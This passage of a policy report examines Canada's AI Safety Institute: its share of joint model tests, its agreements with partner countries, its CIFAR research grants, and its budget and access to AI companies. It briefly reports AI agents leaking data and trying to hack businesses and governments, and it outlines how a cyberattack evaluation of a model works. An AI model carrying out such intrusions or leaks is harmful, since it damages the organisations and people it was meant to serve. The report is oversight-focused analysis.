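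The exercise also showed that agents can struggle to protect sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested this further on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Canada did not take part in that test.

#### Canada's part in the testing

Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya was the only other member with no such record, but it wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent tests. Canada was the only member with no recorded role in leading an exercise, running models or designing new parts of a test.

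That finding is tentative because the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. They also don't explain whether Canada chose its role or lacked the means to do more. Translation and human grading were also very important in these exercises, because the institutes discovered the judges' mistakes through them. The number of Canadian contributors grew from four in the language exercise to nine in the agent exercise.

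An institute that only grades answers depends on others to choose the models and run the tests, so it can't repeat a test when a company releases a new version. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise. The NRC's new lab could make that possible for Canada.

### Guidance instead of test results

CAISI's website lists joint tests and guidance, but no evaluation of a particular model that CAISI carried out alone. Its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, came out on 8 July 2026 as part of the network's series on good practice. The post contains advice for other testers but no new results.

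CAISI wants testers to report a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and a reasonable range for its score if tested again on similar questions would be 74% to 89%. If another model scored 87%, that would therefore be only weak evidence that it is better.

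The same reasoning applies to Canada's own contribution. With 148 prompts and about 85% acceptable answers, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points in each direction, so a small difference between Cantonese and English could easily go unnoticed.

The joint tests also fall short of this later advice because the published results aren't linked to named models. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't disclose which result belongs to which, while Seah and colleagues identify theirs only by size and type. That is defensible in an exercise about methods, and may make it easier for institutes to cooperate with developers, but a hospital or government department can't use the results to choose a model.

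CAISI recommends keeping some material secret, such as instructions for building weapons and successful jailbreaks. It also recommends withholding some of a test's questions, because developers may train later models on anything public. A model trained on the questions can score well without being safer. CAISI argues that members of the network are well placed to keep these private question sets, a job that would suit the NRC's lab.

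### Access to companies' models

What a tester can find out depends on the access it has. From least to most, a government institute might:

- grade answers that another institute has collected;
- send its own prompts to a model that the public can already use;
- test a model before release, or with some safeguards switched off;
- inspect the model's weights, its training records or the company's safety procedures.

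Canada's recorded work in the joint tests is at the first level. The language exercise needed no special permission from a developer because anyone can download both models' weights. One of the two agents in the 2025 exercise had closed weights, but Singapore ran that agent and sent the results to the other institutes.

Canada's memorandum with Cohere includes safety research with CAISI. That research could involve any of the four levels, so the memorandum alone doesn't show that CAISI has inspected an unreleased model. The important details are which models CAISI may test, how long before release, whether it may publish its findings and whether Cohere can end the arrangement.

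The same questions apply to any access that OpenAI gives. Inspecting its internal procedures would also differ from testing a model. An inspector would learn, for example, what the company has told its staff to do when they see a dangerous conversation, but not how the model behaves in one.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). The two agreed to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, and to exchange technical information for developing new tests. CAISI signed an agreement with the Korean institute three weeks later, but that agreement doesn't automatically entitle Canada to anything OpenAI shares with Korea.

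### Agreements with Australia, South Korea and the UK

At a meeting in Canada in mid-2025, the network's members agreed to keep working together even though their policies were moving apart. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that the UK would take over leadership of the network from the US after November. The US had led part of the pilot but did not join the agent exercise. Since then, more of Canada's cooperation has been through agreements with individual countries.

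| Agreement | Firmest undertaking | What the partners may do later |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, March 2026 | Name contacts within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days | Joint studies, testing tools and exchanges of staff |
| South Korea, July 2026 | Exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations; consult regularly | Develop tools and test new ways to reduce risks |
| UK, October 2026 | Hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and testing methods | Exchange staff and coordinate evaluations |

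#### Australia

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Each country pays its own costs, and either can leave with six months' notice. The participating departments may exchange information on models and risks, but the memorandum doesn't authorize them to share classified material.

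The workplan is the easiest promise to check. If the memorandum took effect by 5 March, when Australia published it, the plan was due by about 1 September 2026. A published plan with named projects would let outsiders follow how the general intention is carried out.

The signatures also show that CAISI's executive director, Alexandra Dostal, was a senior assistant deputy minister at ISED and so had wider policy duties. An ISED official signed on Dostal's behalf.

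#### South Korea

CAISI and the Korea AI Safety Institute signed their memorandum directly. In ISED's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), the institutes say they will exchange information, work on common standards for evaluating frontier models, and share experience with synthetic content. Their commitments on testing tools and safeguards are looser. They will "explore opportunities" to develop the tools, and their work "could include" new safeguards.

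The announcement mentions no joint test, budget or deadline. Korea's follow-up to the agent exercise with Singapore is an example of a finished project between two institutes. The two institutes chose a narrow problem, combined their scenarios and scoring rules, ran the tests and published the results. CAISI and its Korean partner could do the same with a subject such as cloned voices, which both have already identified as a concern under synthetic content.

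#### The United Kingdom

The UK agreement may be the most useful to CAISI because the British institute has experience in testing. The two governments published the same text on 13 October 2026, in Canada through ISED and in Britain as the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They said they would hold regular exchanges about what frontier models can do, what new risks the models create and how to test them. They also plan to work on technical standards that both countries can recognize.

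They intend to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. This could be the most valuable part of the renewal. A finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network is useful to defenders, but publishing it could help attackers. CAISI would still need staff with the right clearances to receive such a report.

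In ISED's 2024 *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries said they would put measures in place for secondments, in which staff work temporarily at the partner institute. They also planned to share computing resources, including part of the UK institute's priority access to a British research computer. In their 2026 renewal, they agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and didn't mention sharing compute.

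The softer wording doesn't prove that cooperation has weakened, since the partners may have found other ways to work together and Canada contributed to the British-led Alignment Project. But secondments would address CAISI's most obvious gap. A few Canadian engineers could spend six months running tests in London and bring back practical knowledge that is hard to get from meetings or reports.

### The G7 proposal

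Canada pushed for a stronger international body in September 2026. Solomon met ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an international appeal that began at the UN on 21 September, according to ISED. On 22 September, Solomon said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before companies release them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

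The week before, Carney had suggested the Financial Stability Board as a model. That board coordinates national financial regulators, studies weaknesses in the financial system and recommends common rules. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, so they take effect in a country only when its own authorities carry them out.

A similar board for AI could save countries from each testing the same model separately, and a company might find it easier to deal with one group of testers than with ten. But the board would face two problems that financial regulators have mostly solved. First, banks are legally required to give their supervisors information, while most AI safety institutes have to ask companies for it. Second, someone would need the power to delay a model's release if the board found it unsafe.

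The talks have not yet produced a board. The day after the G7 discussion, Solomon described Canada's role as "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, Canada signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, among them Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as did Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. The UK, South Korea and Australia weren't among the first signatories, but others can still sign.

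The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The signatories also promised to publish evaluation findings that aren't sensitive. They are to use a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks and stress test results. Canada would have to publish more than it has so far.

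BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the companies made their own commitments to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when something goes wrong. The declaration followed incidents in which AI agents tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

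The signatories promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. This is particularly difficult to enforce in Canada because no authority there has general powers over the safety of AI models, and the commission proposed in the online safety bill would deal with chatbots and other online services. Until Parliament gives those powers to a new or existing regulator, Cohere's and OpenAI's promises in Canada depend mainly on their willingness to keep them.

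## How safety funding relates to the research talent programme

CIFAR runs both CAISI's research grants and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, the multi-year awards at the centre of the national AI strategy since 2017. Régis and Papernot, who direct the safety programme, each hold a chair, and *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) listed three of the other nine members of its Research Council as chairholders. This overlap raises the question of whether the grants add to Canada's safety research or mostly support work the chairs would have done anyway.

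### How many grants went to chairs

Brooks and Davidson identified which winners were chairs when they announced the awards, so the chairs can be counted. The first person named on a project usually leads it, although the announcements don't always say so. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* names four co-directors of the Solution Networks but doesn't describe any of them as a chair.

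| Awards | Projects | Chair named first | At least one chair on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, June 2025 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | 0 | None among the co-directors |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | At least 15 |

The exception in June 2025 was the project on knowledge graphs, which lists Bagheri first but includes a chair, Jian Tang. In the Alignment Project, the exception was Kahn. The two chairs in the March 2026 round, Zhijing Jin and Kevin Leyton-Brown, joined projects led by a sociotechnical researcher.

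Chairs are named first on half of the projects, but these projects receive only about a third of the money (roughly $1.4 million of $4.2 million). The two Solution Networks, the largest awards, account for most of the difference. At least 16 of the 24 teams include someone from Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute, where most chairs work.

About 12% of CIFAR's chairs have received money from CAISI's programme. The award lists name 15 different chairs, one of them twice, and CIFAR had 126 chairs in 2024–25. The government has therefore not redirected the talent programme as a whole towards safety.

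In February 2025, CIFAR announced that one chair, Sheila McIlraith, was an adviser on the Research Council, and that June it awarded McIlraith one of the first ten grants. This doesn't show that McIlraith had any part in the decision to award it.

#### How the rules affected the count

By 2020, CIFAR was giving out Catalyst grants for AI research in general. The University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*, an undated notice to its researchers, describes a competition that paid up to $50,000 a year for up to two years and required one applicant to be a current chair. The partners on an application also had to work at different institutions and belong to different AI institutes if they belonged to any, and they could not have published together before.

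The last condition meant that every general grant funded a new partnership. CIFAR can't have kept it for the first safety round, because six of the ten winning projects had only one investigator. A chair could therefore receive a safety grant to continue working with the same laboratory and colleagues.

The March 2026 competition had nearly the opposite effect because the lead applicant needed expertise in the social sciences or humanities, which ruled out most chairs. The rule did not exclude Régis, a law professor, or Geoffrey Rockwell, a chair at Amii who sits on the Research Council and works in philosophy and media studies. The fall from nine chairs to none is mostly a result of this rule, so it is weak evidence about whether chairs had lost interest in safety.

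The Alignment Project offers the fairest comparison between chairs and other researchers, because CIFAR encouraged anyone interested to apply. Chairs still won three of the four Canadian awards that Brooks announced. Four awards are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests chairs would win a large share of technical safety grants even without rules that favoured them.

### What the grants add to a chair

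A chair supports one established researcher's work for several years, including the training of students. Safety grants are smaller and shorter, but they must be spent on safety. They also pay for people the chairs programme doesn't directly fund.

#### Postdoctoral fellows

A postdoctoral fellow has finished a doctorate and does research for a few years before finding a permanent job. Each of the ten grants from June 2025 could support up to two fellows, or 20 in total. A $100,000 grant could pay two fellows $50,000 each only if the project spent nothing on equipment, travel or compute. Many teams probably hired one fellow or also used other money, such as a chair's own funding.

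For the second round, CIFAR offered to help the winners find fellows, who could then join its community of AI safety postdoctoral researchers. This community could matter more than the salaries, because a fellow who works on safety in a psychology or economics department may have no colleagues in the field. Contacts at other universities could make it easier to keep working on safety.

In the summary of the programme's first year, Davidson counted more than 55 experts but gave no separate figure for postdoctoral fellows. An Amii article names one fellow, James Benoit, in connection with the Catalyst Projects.

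#### Amii's safety team

According to the same article by Lefaivre Škopac, Amii's five-person Trust and Safety team studies weaknesses in the most advanced models and looks for new safeguards, drawing on Amii's long experience with reinforcement learning. The team also advises companies that want to use AI safely.

A team like this is better suited to some work than a professor's laboratory. Students and fellows need publications and leave after a few years, while an engineer can spend months building and maintaining testing software. An institute can also move its staff to an urgent problem without asking for new proposals. Amii spent most of 2025 recruiting and choosing a research agenda, and its projects were under way by January 2026.

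#### Researchers from other fields

Only two of the 24 people named in the March 2026 awards hold chairs, compared with 11 of the 16 named in the June 2025 round. The later projects brought in specialists in psychology, economics, political science and Indigenous governance, and the Solution Network on courts has a lawyer as co-director.

The chairs programme would have been a slow way to reach most of these people, because it gives long-term support to researchers whose main subject is AI. A psychologist who studies empathy, for example, may want to spend only two years on chatbots. A grant of up to $140,000 can cover that work without committing either side for longer.

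### Whether the grants pay for new research

CIFAR presents the overlap with the chairs as an advantage. Canada had already spent years recruiting AI researchers, and small grants could draw them into safety research faster than a new recruitment drive. According to Lowey, Papernot said in a February 2025 webinar that the programme was meant to benefit from the country's earlier investments in AI. CIFAR announced the first ten grants less than seven months after the government launched CAISI. The grants could also be small because universities already paid the professors and the laboratories existed.

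A sceptic would answer that many of these professors were already working on safety, and that the government paid extra for research it was already supporting and then counted it as an achievement of the new institute. If chairs' ordinary funding was already flexible enough for them to take up safety, as people told ISED's evaluators, they didn't need CAISI's money to do so.

Several of the first projects fit the sceptic's description. CIPHER began about two years before its grant. Bengio had already led the international report on AI safety. Four months before McIlraith's award, a CIFAR profile mentioned her recent work on safety and alignment. The first of her two papers on checking AI agents credits the chairs programme but not the Catalyst grant.

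The list of Catalyst awards that CIFAR has published since 2020 contains examples of both continuity and change:

- Jean-François Godbout received a grant in 2020 for work on political misinformation and another in 2026 for correcting false beliefs with AI. The technology is new, but the subject is similar.
- Elliot Creager worked on auditing AI models under a 2024 grant, then joined the 2026 project on voting over how a model should behave. Both concern the oversight of AI, but the methods are different.
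- Linglong Kong, a chair, studied the privacy risks of artificial health data under a grant from 2022–23. Kong's 2026 award is for correcting models that misbehave after release, which is a clear change of subject.

CIFAR's safety grants ran alongside its older general competition for a time, so they were not simply that competition renamed. *CIFAR funds seven high-risk, high-reward AI projects* (Brooks and Sposini, 2025) reported on a round of general grants in March 2025, three months before the first safety awards. However, CIFAR's list has only safety projects under 2025 and 2026, so the general competition may have paused since then.

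Even a grant to someone who already works on safety can add research, for example by paying for a fellow the laboratory couldn't otherwise afford. The real test is what would have happened without the money. The ten grants from June 2025 cost $1 million in total, so the price of each additional project depends on how many would have gone ahead anyway:

| Projects that would have happened anyway | Additional projects | Cost of each additional project |
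|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 5 | $200,000 |
| 8 | 2 | $500,000 |

CIFAR's claim that it uses existing talent cheaply is strong if the top row of the table is accurate and weak if the bottom row is. Three kinds of evidence would help show which row is closest to the truth.

#### People new to safety research

CIFAR could count how many recipients had published on AI safety before their grant and how many continued after it ended, but it hasn't published such a count. Counting chair holders is a poor substitute, because people outside the chairs programme may be experienced in safety. Godbout's team, for instance, includes researchers from FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

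Some recipients appear to be newcomers. Kahn's project takes its data from high-energy physics, and the rules for the March 2026 round were meant to attract people from outside computer science. The newcomers' grants last two years at most, so it is harder to predict whether they will stay.

#### What the fellows do next

Régis said the programme should train the researchers who will later lead the field. Under the federal agreement with CIFAR, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database, the research is also expected to help develop and retain highly qualified people. The fellows' later jobs are therefore a direct measure of whether the programme is achieving what the government funded it to do.

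CIFAR doesn't appear to have published any results yet, partly because the first grants lasted one year and many of the fellows will only recently have moved on. If all 20 places were filled and 14 fellows stayed in safety research, the share would be 70%, but with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. CIFAR would also need to compare them with fellows from the same laboratories who had no safety grant, because some of those would have gone into safety too.

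#### Work that would not have happened

The best comparison would be between grant recipients and applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The more of those unsuccessful applicants who carried out their projects with other money, the less the grants probably added. CIFAR has the names and scores needed for this study, but its announcements don't give the number of applications.

Until CIFAR publishes evidence of this kind, the award lists allow only a rough judgement. The sceptic's argument is strongest for the June 2025 round, in which several chairholders received money for research they had already begun. It is much weaker for the March 2026 round and the Solution Networks, which together account for about 60% of the money and mostly funded people who do not hold chairs. The programme seems to have started with the researchers closest to it and later supported a wider group.

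### The plan for nearly 200 chairs

In AI for All, ISED promised to increase chairs from 130 to nearly 200, which McLauchlan put at roughly 70 more appointments. The increase may matter more for safety research than another round of small grants, because a university can't build a professor's career on one or two years of funding. A chair can support a researcher for long enough to form a group and train several students.

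None of the new chairs is reserved for safety. The strategy calls for people who can evaluate the safety of advanced models, but also build them, turn research into products and train students. CAISI's additional $50 million is a separate commitment to track risks, conduct technical research and evaluate models. If the new chairs received safety grants at the same rate as the existing ones, about eight of the 70 would get one.

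CIFAR has started making appointments. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reports six new chairs and one renewal as part of AI for All, and UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) dates from October. The six new chairs are about 9% of the planned increase, and CIFAR must also replace any who leave. The strategy doesn't set a date for reaching 200 chairs.

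At least one of the six works on safety. AJung Moon, an engineer at McGill, develops ways to test whether a whole robot is safe before anyone uses it, borrowing methods from industries such as aviation. Moon isn't among the named recipients of CAISI's Catalyst or Alignment Project grants. The government therefore also funds safety research through the chairs programme, and a count of CAISI's awards misses it.

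## How much capacity the institute has

Grants and chairs provide Canada with researchers who study AI safety, but examining a company's new model takes money, technical staff, compute and access to the model, plus legal power if the company refuses to cooperate. CAISI has enough money for occasional tests of its own. Its access to models depends on what each company agrees to, and it can't compel any company to cooperate.

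### Money and staff

CAISI's first $50 million averages $10 million a year. After CIFAR's share, about $4.6 million a year is left for the ISED office, the NRC's projects and joint tests.

The UK committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That was worth roughly $170 million in 2023, more than three times CAISI's first five-year budget. The gap in money probably overstates the gap in expertise, because the British government was building a technical team almost from nothing, while Canada planned to use laboratories and professors it already paid for.

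AI companies spend far more than either government. A month after the launch, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) predicted that the next generation of general-purpose systems would cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. An institute doesn't have to match that spending, because testing a model costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to build one, but it has to repeat its tests whenever a company releases a new version.

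ISED hasn't given a staff number in its main public descriptions of CAISI. Its web page for the institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, mentions "in-house expertise", and its 2025 briefing note mentions a dedicated office for policy and international work. The budget gives a rough upper limit on staff. At an assumed $150,000 per person each year, $4.6 million would pay for about 30 people if CAISI spent nothing on equipment, travel or computing. The office probably has far fewer technical specialists than that because it also needs policy staff, although the NRC may pay some researchers from its own budget.

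At a hearing on 14 April, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Denise Batters asked Solomon whether the roughly 17 people in his political office outnumbered the public servants assigned directly to his portfolio. Solomon replied that ISED's officials gave the ministry their full support, but he gave no number. Because the question covered the whole portfolio, an exact number would not have shown how many people CAISI employs.

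### Compute

The compute CAISI needs depends on the kind of model it tests. When a company runs a model on its own servers, testers send it prompts over the internet and pay for each use, so they need little hardware beyond the computers that run the test.

A model with openly available weights is more demanding to test because the testers may have to run it themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus extra memory while it runs. CAISI could rent machines of this size for ordinary tests, but it would need a secure site for a confidential model or for results that could help an attacker.

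One possible site is the planned secure facility of Shared Services Canada and the NRC, for which the government has set aside $95 million, according to ISED's June 2026 briefing note. That money isn't part of CAISI's budget, and nothing published gives the institute a right to use the facility.

### Access without legal power

CAISI gained its most notable access so far through political pressure. After a fatal school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026, the federal government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa over its failure to warn officials about activity on the attacker's accounts. Minister Solomon told the Senate that the company's description of its safety protocols had been disappointing. He then met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and made five requests, including one to let CAISI examine those protocols.

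On 10 April, Minister Solomon said the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Four days later, he told senators that the institute's assessment would help the government decide how to regulate companies like OpenAI. In July, the institute's web page didn't list a report on OpenAI.

The case shows that a company may give CAISI access without a legal order. But it did so only after a tragedy, a public summons and a meeting with the chief executive, and the government can't rely on such a process for every new model. The access also covered the company's procedures, not the testing of its models.

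At CAISI's launch, an official told Hemmadi that the government hadn't decided whether to ask for models before their release. Melika Carroll of Cohere said in the same article that start-ups would be more willing to take part if tests covered what their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Carroll also wanted governments to accept one another's results, so that companies wouldn't have to repeat a test in each country. Both ideas would make voluntary testing cheaper for companies, but they would do little to persuade a developer to take a test that might delay a profitable release.

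No general Canadian law fills this gap. In February 2026, ISED's associate deputy minister, Mark Schaan, told a Senate committee that Canada did not yet have a general statute specific to AI. He objected to calling AI unregulated, since privacy law covers the use of personal data and there are rules for AI in finance, transport and medical devices (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). A regulator in one of these fields could act on a CAISI finding about, say, a medical product, but none of the rules Schaan cited would let CAISI demand access to a general-purpose model.

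The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, lists the technical evaluation of advanced models as one of CAISI's core activities but classifies the institute under advisory bodies, offices or processes.

### How other institutes compare

An institute's testing record shows what it can do more directly than its budget does. The table compares CAISI with its British and American counterparts and with the institute in South Korea, another middle power.

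| Institute | Testing on record | Access to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Translation, grading and analysis in joint tests | OpenAI's safety protocols; a memorandum with Cohere that includes safety research |
| United Kingdom | Helped run the network's pilot test; led the cybersecurity part of the 2025 agent test | Eight developers agreed in 2023 to testing before release, though the institute later struggled to get it |
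| United States | Helped run the pilot; looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Understandings with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024; early access to ChatGPT Agent |
| South Korea | Tested agents for data leaks with Singapore | A 2026 memorandum with OpenAI on methods and benchmarks |

CAISI has the most limited record of the four institutes. South Korea is the most useful comparison for Canada, because Korea's work with Singapore suggests that a country can run a test without a budget as large as Britain's.

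The British and American institutes both started without regulatory powers, so legal power doesn't explain their lead. The US government can pressure developers based in its territory in other ways. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported in June 2026 that the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before. Canada has no comparable way to pressure foreign developers.

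### The second $50 million

In AI for All, the government promised $50 million to "expand the capabilities" of CAISI. ISED's briefing note, dated four days after the strategy, calls the money "additional" to the first $50 million, and Riehl described it as a top-up to an existing programme. The money therefore appears to be new, not a second announcement of the 2024 funding.

The period that the $50 million covers is less clear. The Prime Minister's announcement describes AI for All as a plan for the next five years, but neither the announcement nor the commitment in the strategy gives a spending schedule for CAISI. CFJC Today, a British Columbia news site, called the whole strategy "light on timelines and details". The schedule matters because the money could more than double the institute's annual budget for a few years or only keep it open for longer. Both outcomes assume that CAISI spends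 this money and its earlier funding evenly, and that the earlier funding lasts until March 2029.

| If the second $50 million covers | Average a year, April 2026 to March 2029 | Average a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Three years from April 2026 | $26.7 million | Nothing yet announced |
| Five years from April 2026 | $20 million | $10 million until March 2031 |
| Five years from April 2029 | $10 million | $10 million until March 2034 |

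The first option would suit a government that wanted a testing team quickly, but specialists might hesitate to join an institute with no funding after 2029. The last option would offer more security but no growth, which makes it unlikely given the promise to expand CAISI's capabilities.

The money has been announced, but Parliament still has to approve it through the estimates. ISED doesn't appear to have published a schedule or an agreement for spending it, so outsiders don't know when the expansion will start.

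Any hiring or construction is also hard to attribute to the new sum. The NRC's advertisement for a head of its AI Safety Lab closed on 8 June, four days after the launch of AI for All, so the NRC had probably planned the lab before the launch. CAISI's first blog post and its agreements with South Korea and the UK came later, but none required a larger technical team.

The strategy says the money will help CAISI track emerging risks, carry out technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The briefing note says "transparency evaluations" instead, which could mean tests of how open a company is about its model. The Prime Minister's announcement matches the strategy, so the note's wording is probably a mistake. If the government means evaluations that the public can examine, CAISI would have to start publishing results for named models, which would be a bigger change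 than another round of research grants.

### What a cyber evaluation would take

The UK institute tests whether the most advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Suppose CAISI wanted to find out whether a new model could break into a company's network. A typical evaluation would go like this:

1. Security specialists build an isolated copy of a company network, with realistic defences.
2. Engineers connect the model to the tools a human attacker would use and give it a goal, such as copying a protected file.
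3. They run the model many times, with a limit on the time or money it can use in each attempt.
4. Specialists read the records to check that each success was a real break-in and not the result of a mistake in the set-up.
5. They compare the model's results with those of human experts on the same network.
6. Officials decide what to publish and what to send only to the people who defend real networks.

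The number of attempts matters because a model can behave differently each time. By the same calculation as for rare failures, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. The limit falls to 14% after 20 failed attempts and 5% after 60. A brief demonstration would therefore be poor evidence that a model is harmless.

The next table prices a 60-attempt test. The numbers are assumptions, meant only to show the scale.

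| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six specialists for four months, at $150,000 a year each | $300,000 |
| Computers and outside help to build the network | $150,000 |
| 60 attempts at $500 each | $30,000 |
| Total | $480,000 |

This is about a tenth of the $4.6 million a year that the first funding leaves for the ISED office and the NRC. Keeping the six specialists all year would cost $900,000, or about a fifth of that amount. CAISI could therefore afford an occasional test like this without the second $50 million. The total would rise by only a quarter if each attempt cost five times as much, because most of the money goes to people.

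#### Finding the people

Few people understand both network attacks and AI agents, but a team can combine the two kinds of expertise. OpenAI described an example from its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2025. The centre brought together experts in cybersecurity and in AI agent security. They studied ChatGPT Agent before its release to learn how it was built, then looked for weaknesses in the released version.

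The NRC's cybersecurity work and planned AI Safety Lab give CAISI some initial capacity, although the NRC was still recruiting the lab's leader in June 2026.

Other parts of the federal government also have specialists. In April, Solomon told the Senate that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had just published guidance for businesses on the threat from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. If the centre lent CAISI a few people to build the network and check the attacks, the institute could start sooner than if it had to hire a full team.

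#### Getting the right version of the model

Access is probably the harder problem. A publicly available model may refuse to attack a network, so a failed test could mean that its safeguards work, that it lacks the skill, or both. To measure the skill, testers need a version with the safeguards off. They also need it before release if their findings are to influence how the company releases the model.

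CAISI doesn't appear to have published an agreement that guarantees this. In April, Senator Claude Carignan asked Solomon whether Canadian agencies could join Glasswing, a group that Anthropic had given Mythos so that members could find their own vulnerabilities. Solomon said that the ministry and CAISI were in productive talks with the company but wouldn't say whether Canada was in the group. Joining would help Canada defend its networks, but it wouldn't necessarily allow CAISI to test the model independently and publish the results.

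Joining a British test is probably the quickest option, since Canada and the UK are already exploring coordinated evaluations. The UK would still decide what to test unless the two countries agreed otherwise, and a developer might not let the UK share an unreleased model with Canada.

### Whether Canada is too small to influence developers

Critics of Canada's position worry more about its leverage than about the number of employees. The June 2026 BetaKit article covers a meeting of policy specialists at the British High Commission in Ottawa, held under rules that kept most speakers anonymous. One adviser said that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in the development of AI capabilities. The adviser wanted middle powers to form a coalition that companies would have to take seriously.

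Others fault the government for not setting firmer rules at home. National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* reports that experts doubted AI for All would hold technology companies accountable, and *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* mentions critics who said the strategy lacked safety guardrails. A larger budget for CAISI wouldn't answer this objection, because the institute can't order anyone to fix a dangerous flaw it finds.

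*Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, published by the Ontario think tank CIGI, argues that a separate Canadian set of AI rules could do more harm than good. A company that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans has little choice but to follow European rules, but Canada's market is too small to have the same effect. More than 98% of Canadian technology firms are small or micro-sized, and 85% have fewer than ten employees, so few have the staff to deal with another set of requirements.

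This is a good argument against a law covering every firm that uses AI, but a weaker one against a law covering only the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, because a ten-person firm would be exempt. A foreign developer could still respond to the narrower law by withholding its model from Canada. OpenAI's cooperation after Tumbler Ridge suggests that large companies care about their position in the country, but examining documents costs a company much less than delaying a product.

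#### A specialized role

Soon after CAISI opened, Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, who also work at CIGI, proposed that Canada address the problem of size by specializing in areas such as safety research, evaluation, governance and verification methods. They thought the country was unlikely to produce the next OpenAI or Anthropic. They wanted CAISI to focus on the most severe global risks, including loss of control over AI, and to study who should decide whether a dangerous system may be developed.

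ISED similarly says that the partnership with the UK combines Canada's strength in research with British expertise in testing. This division of labour is sensible as long as the partners share what they learn. For instance, a small institute that develops a better way to measure rare failures could improve tests in ten countries, even if other institutes run most of them.

The weakness of this plan is that Canada would depend on its partners' priorities. If the UK tested a model for biological weapons risks while Canada was worried about attacks on its power grid, CAISI would have to run its own test or wait. CAISI also needs enough practical experience to judge whether a partner's results are sound. A specialized institute therefore doesn't need a large testing team, but it probably needs a small one.

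#### Reliance on universities

The government also defends CAISI's small staff by saying that the institute can draw on the whole Canadian research community. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing book for Solomon, ranks the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs third in the world for research impact per researcher, behind Google and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Informatics. A government institute of CAISI's size could not hire that many leading scientists itself.

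This is a strong reply for developing new methods, but it is less convincing for urgent or confidential tests. A professor has students to teach and papers to publish, and may be unable to keep results secret or put other work aside when a company offers two weeks of early access. According to the same briefing book, Canadian research centres also face rising compute costs, international competition for staff and a shortage of flexible funding. CAISI can draw on outside researchers' expertise, but it still needs employees who are available at short notice.

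### Whether adoption overshadows safety

Another criticism is about the government's priorities. After the November 2025 budget, Chartier-Edwards and colleagues (2025) argued in *Federal budget 2025* that federal funding was aimed mainly at adoption and played down regulation and guardrails. They also thought the plan overlooked the risks of relying too heavily on AI. AI for All, which came seven months later, gave CAISI more money but kept business adoption as a main target.

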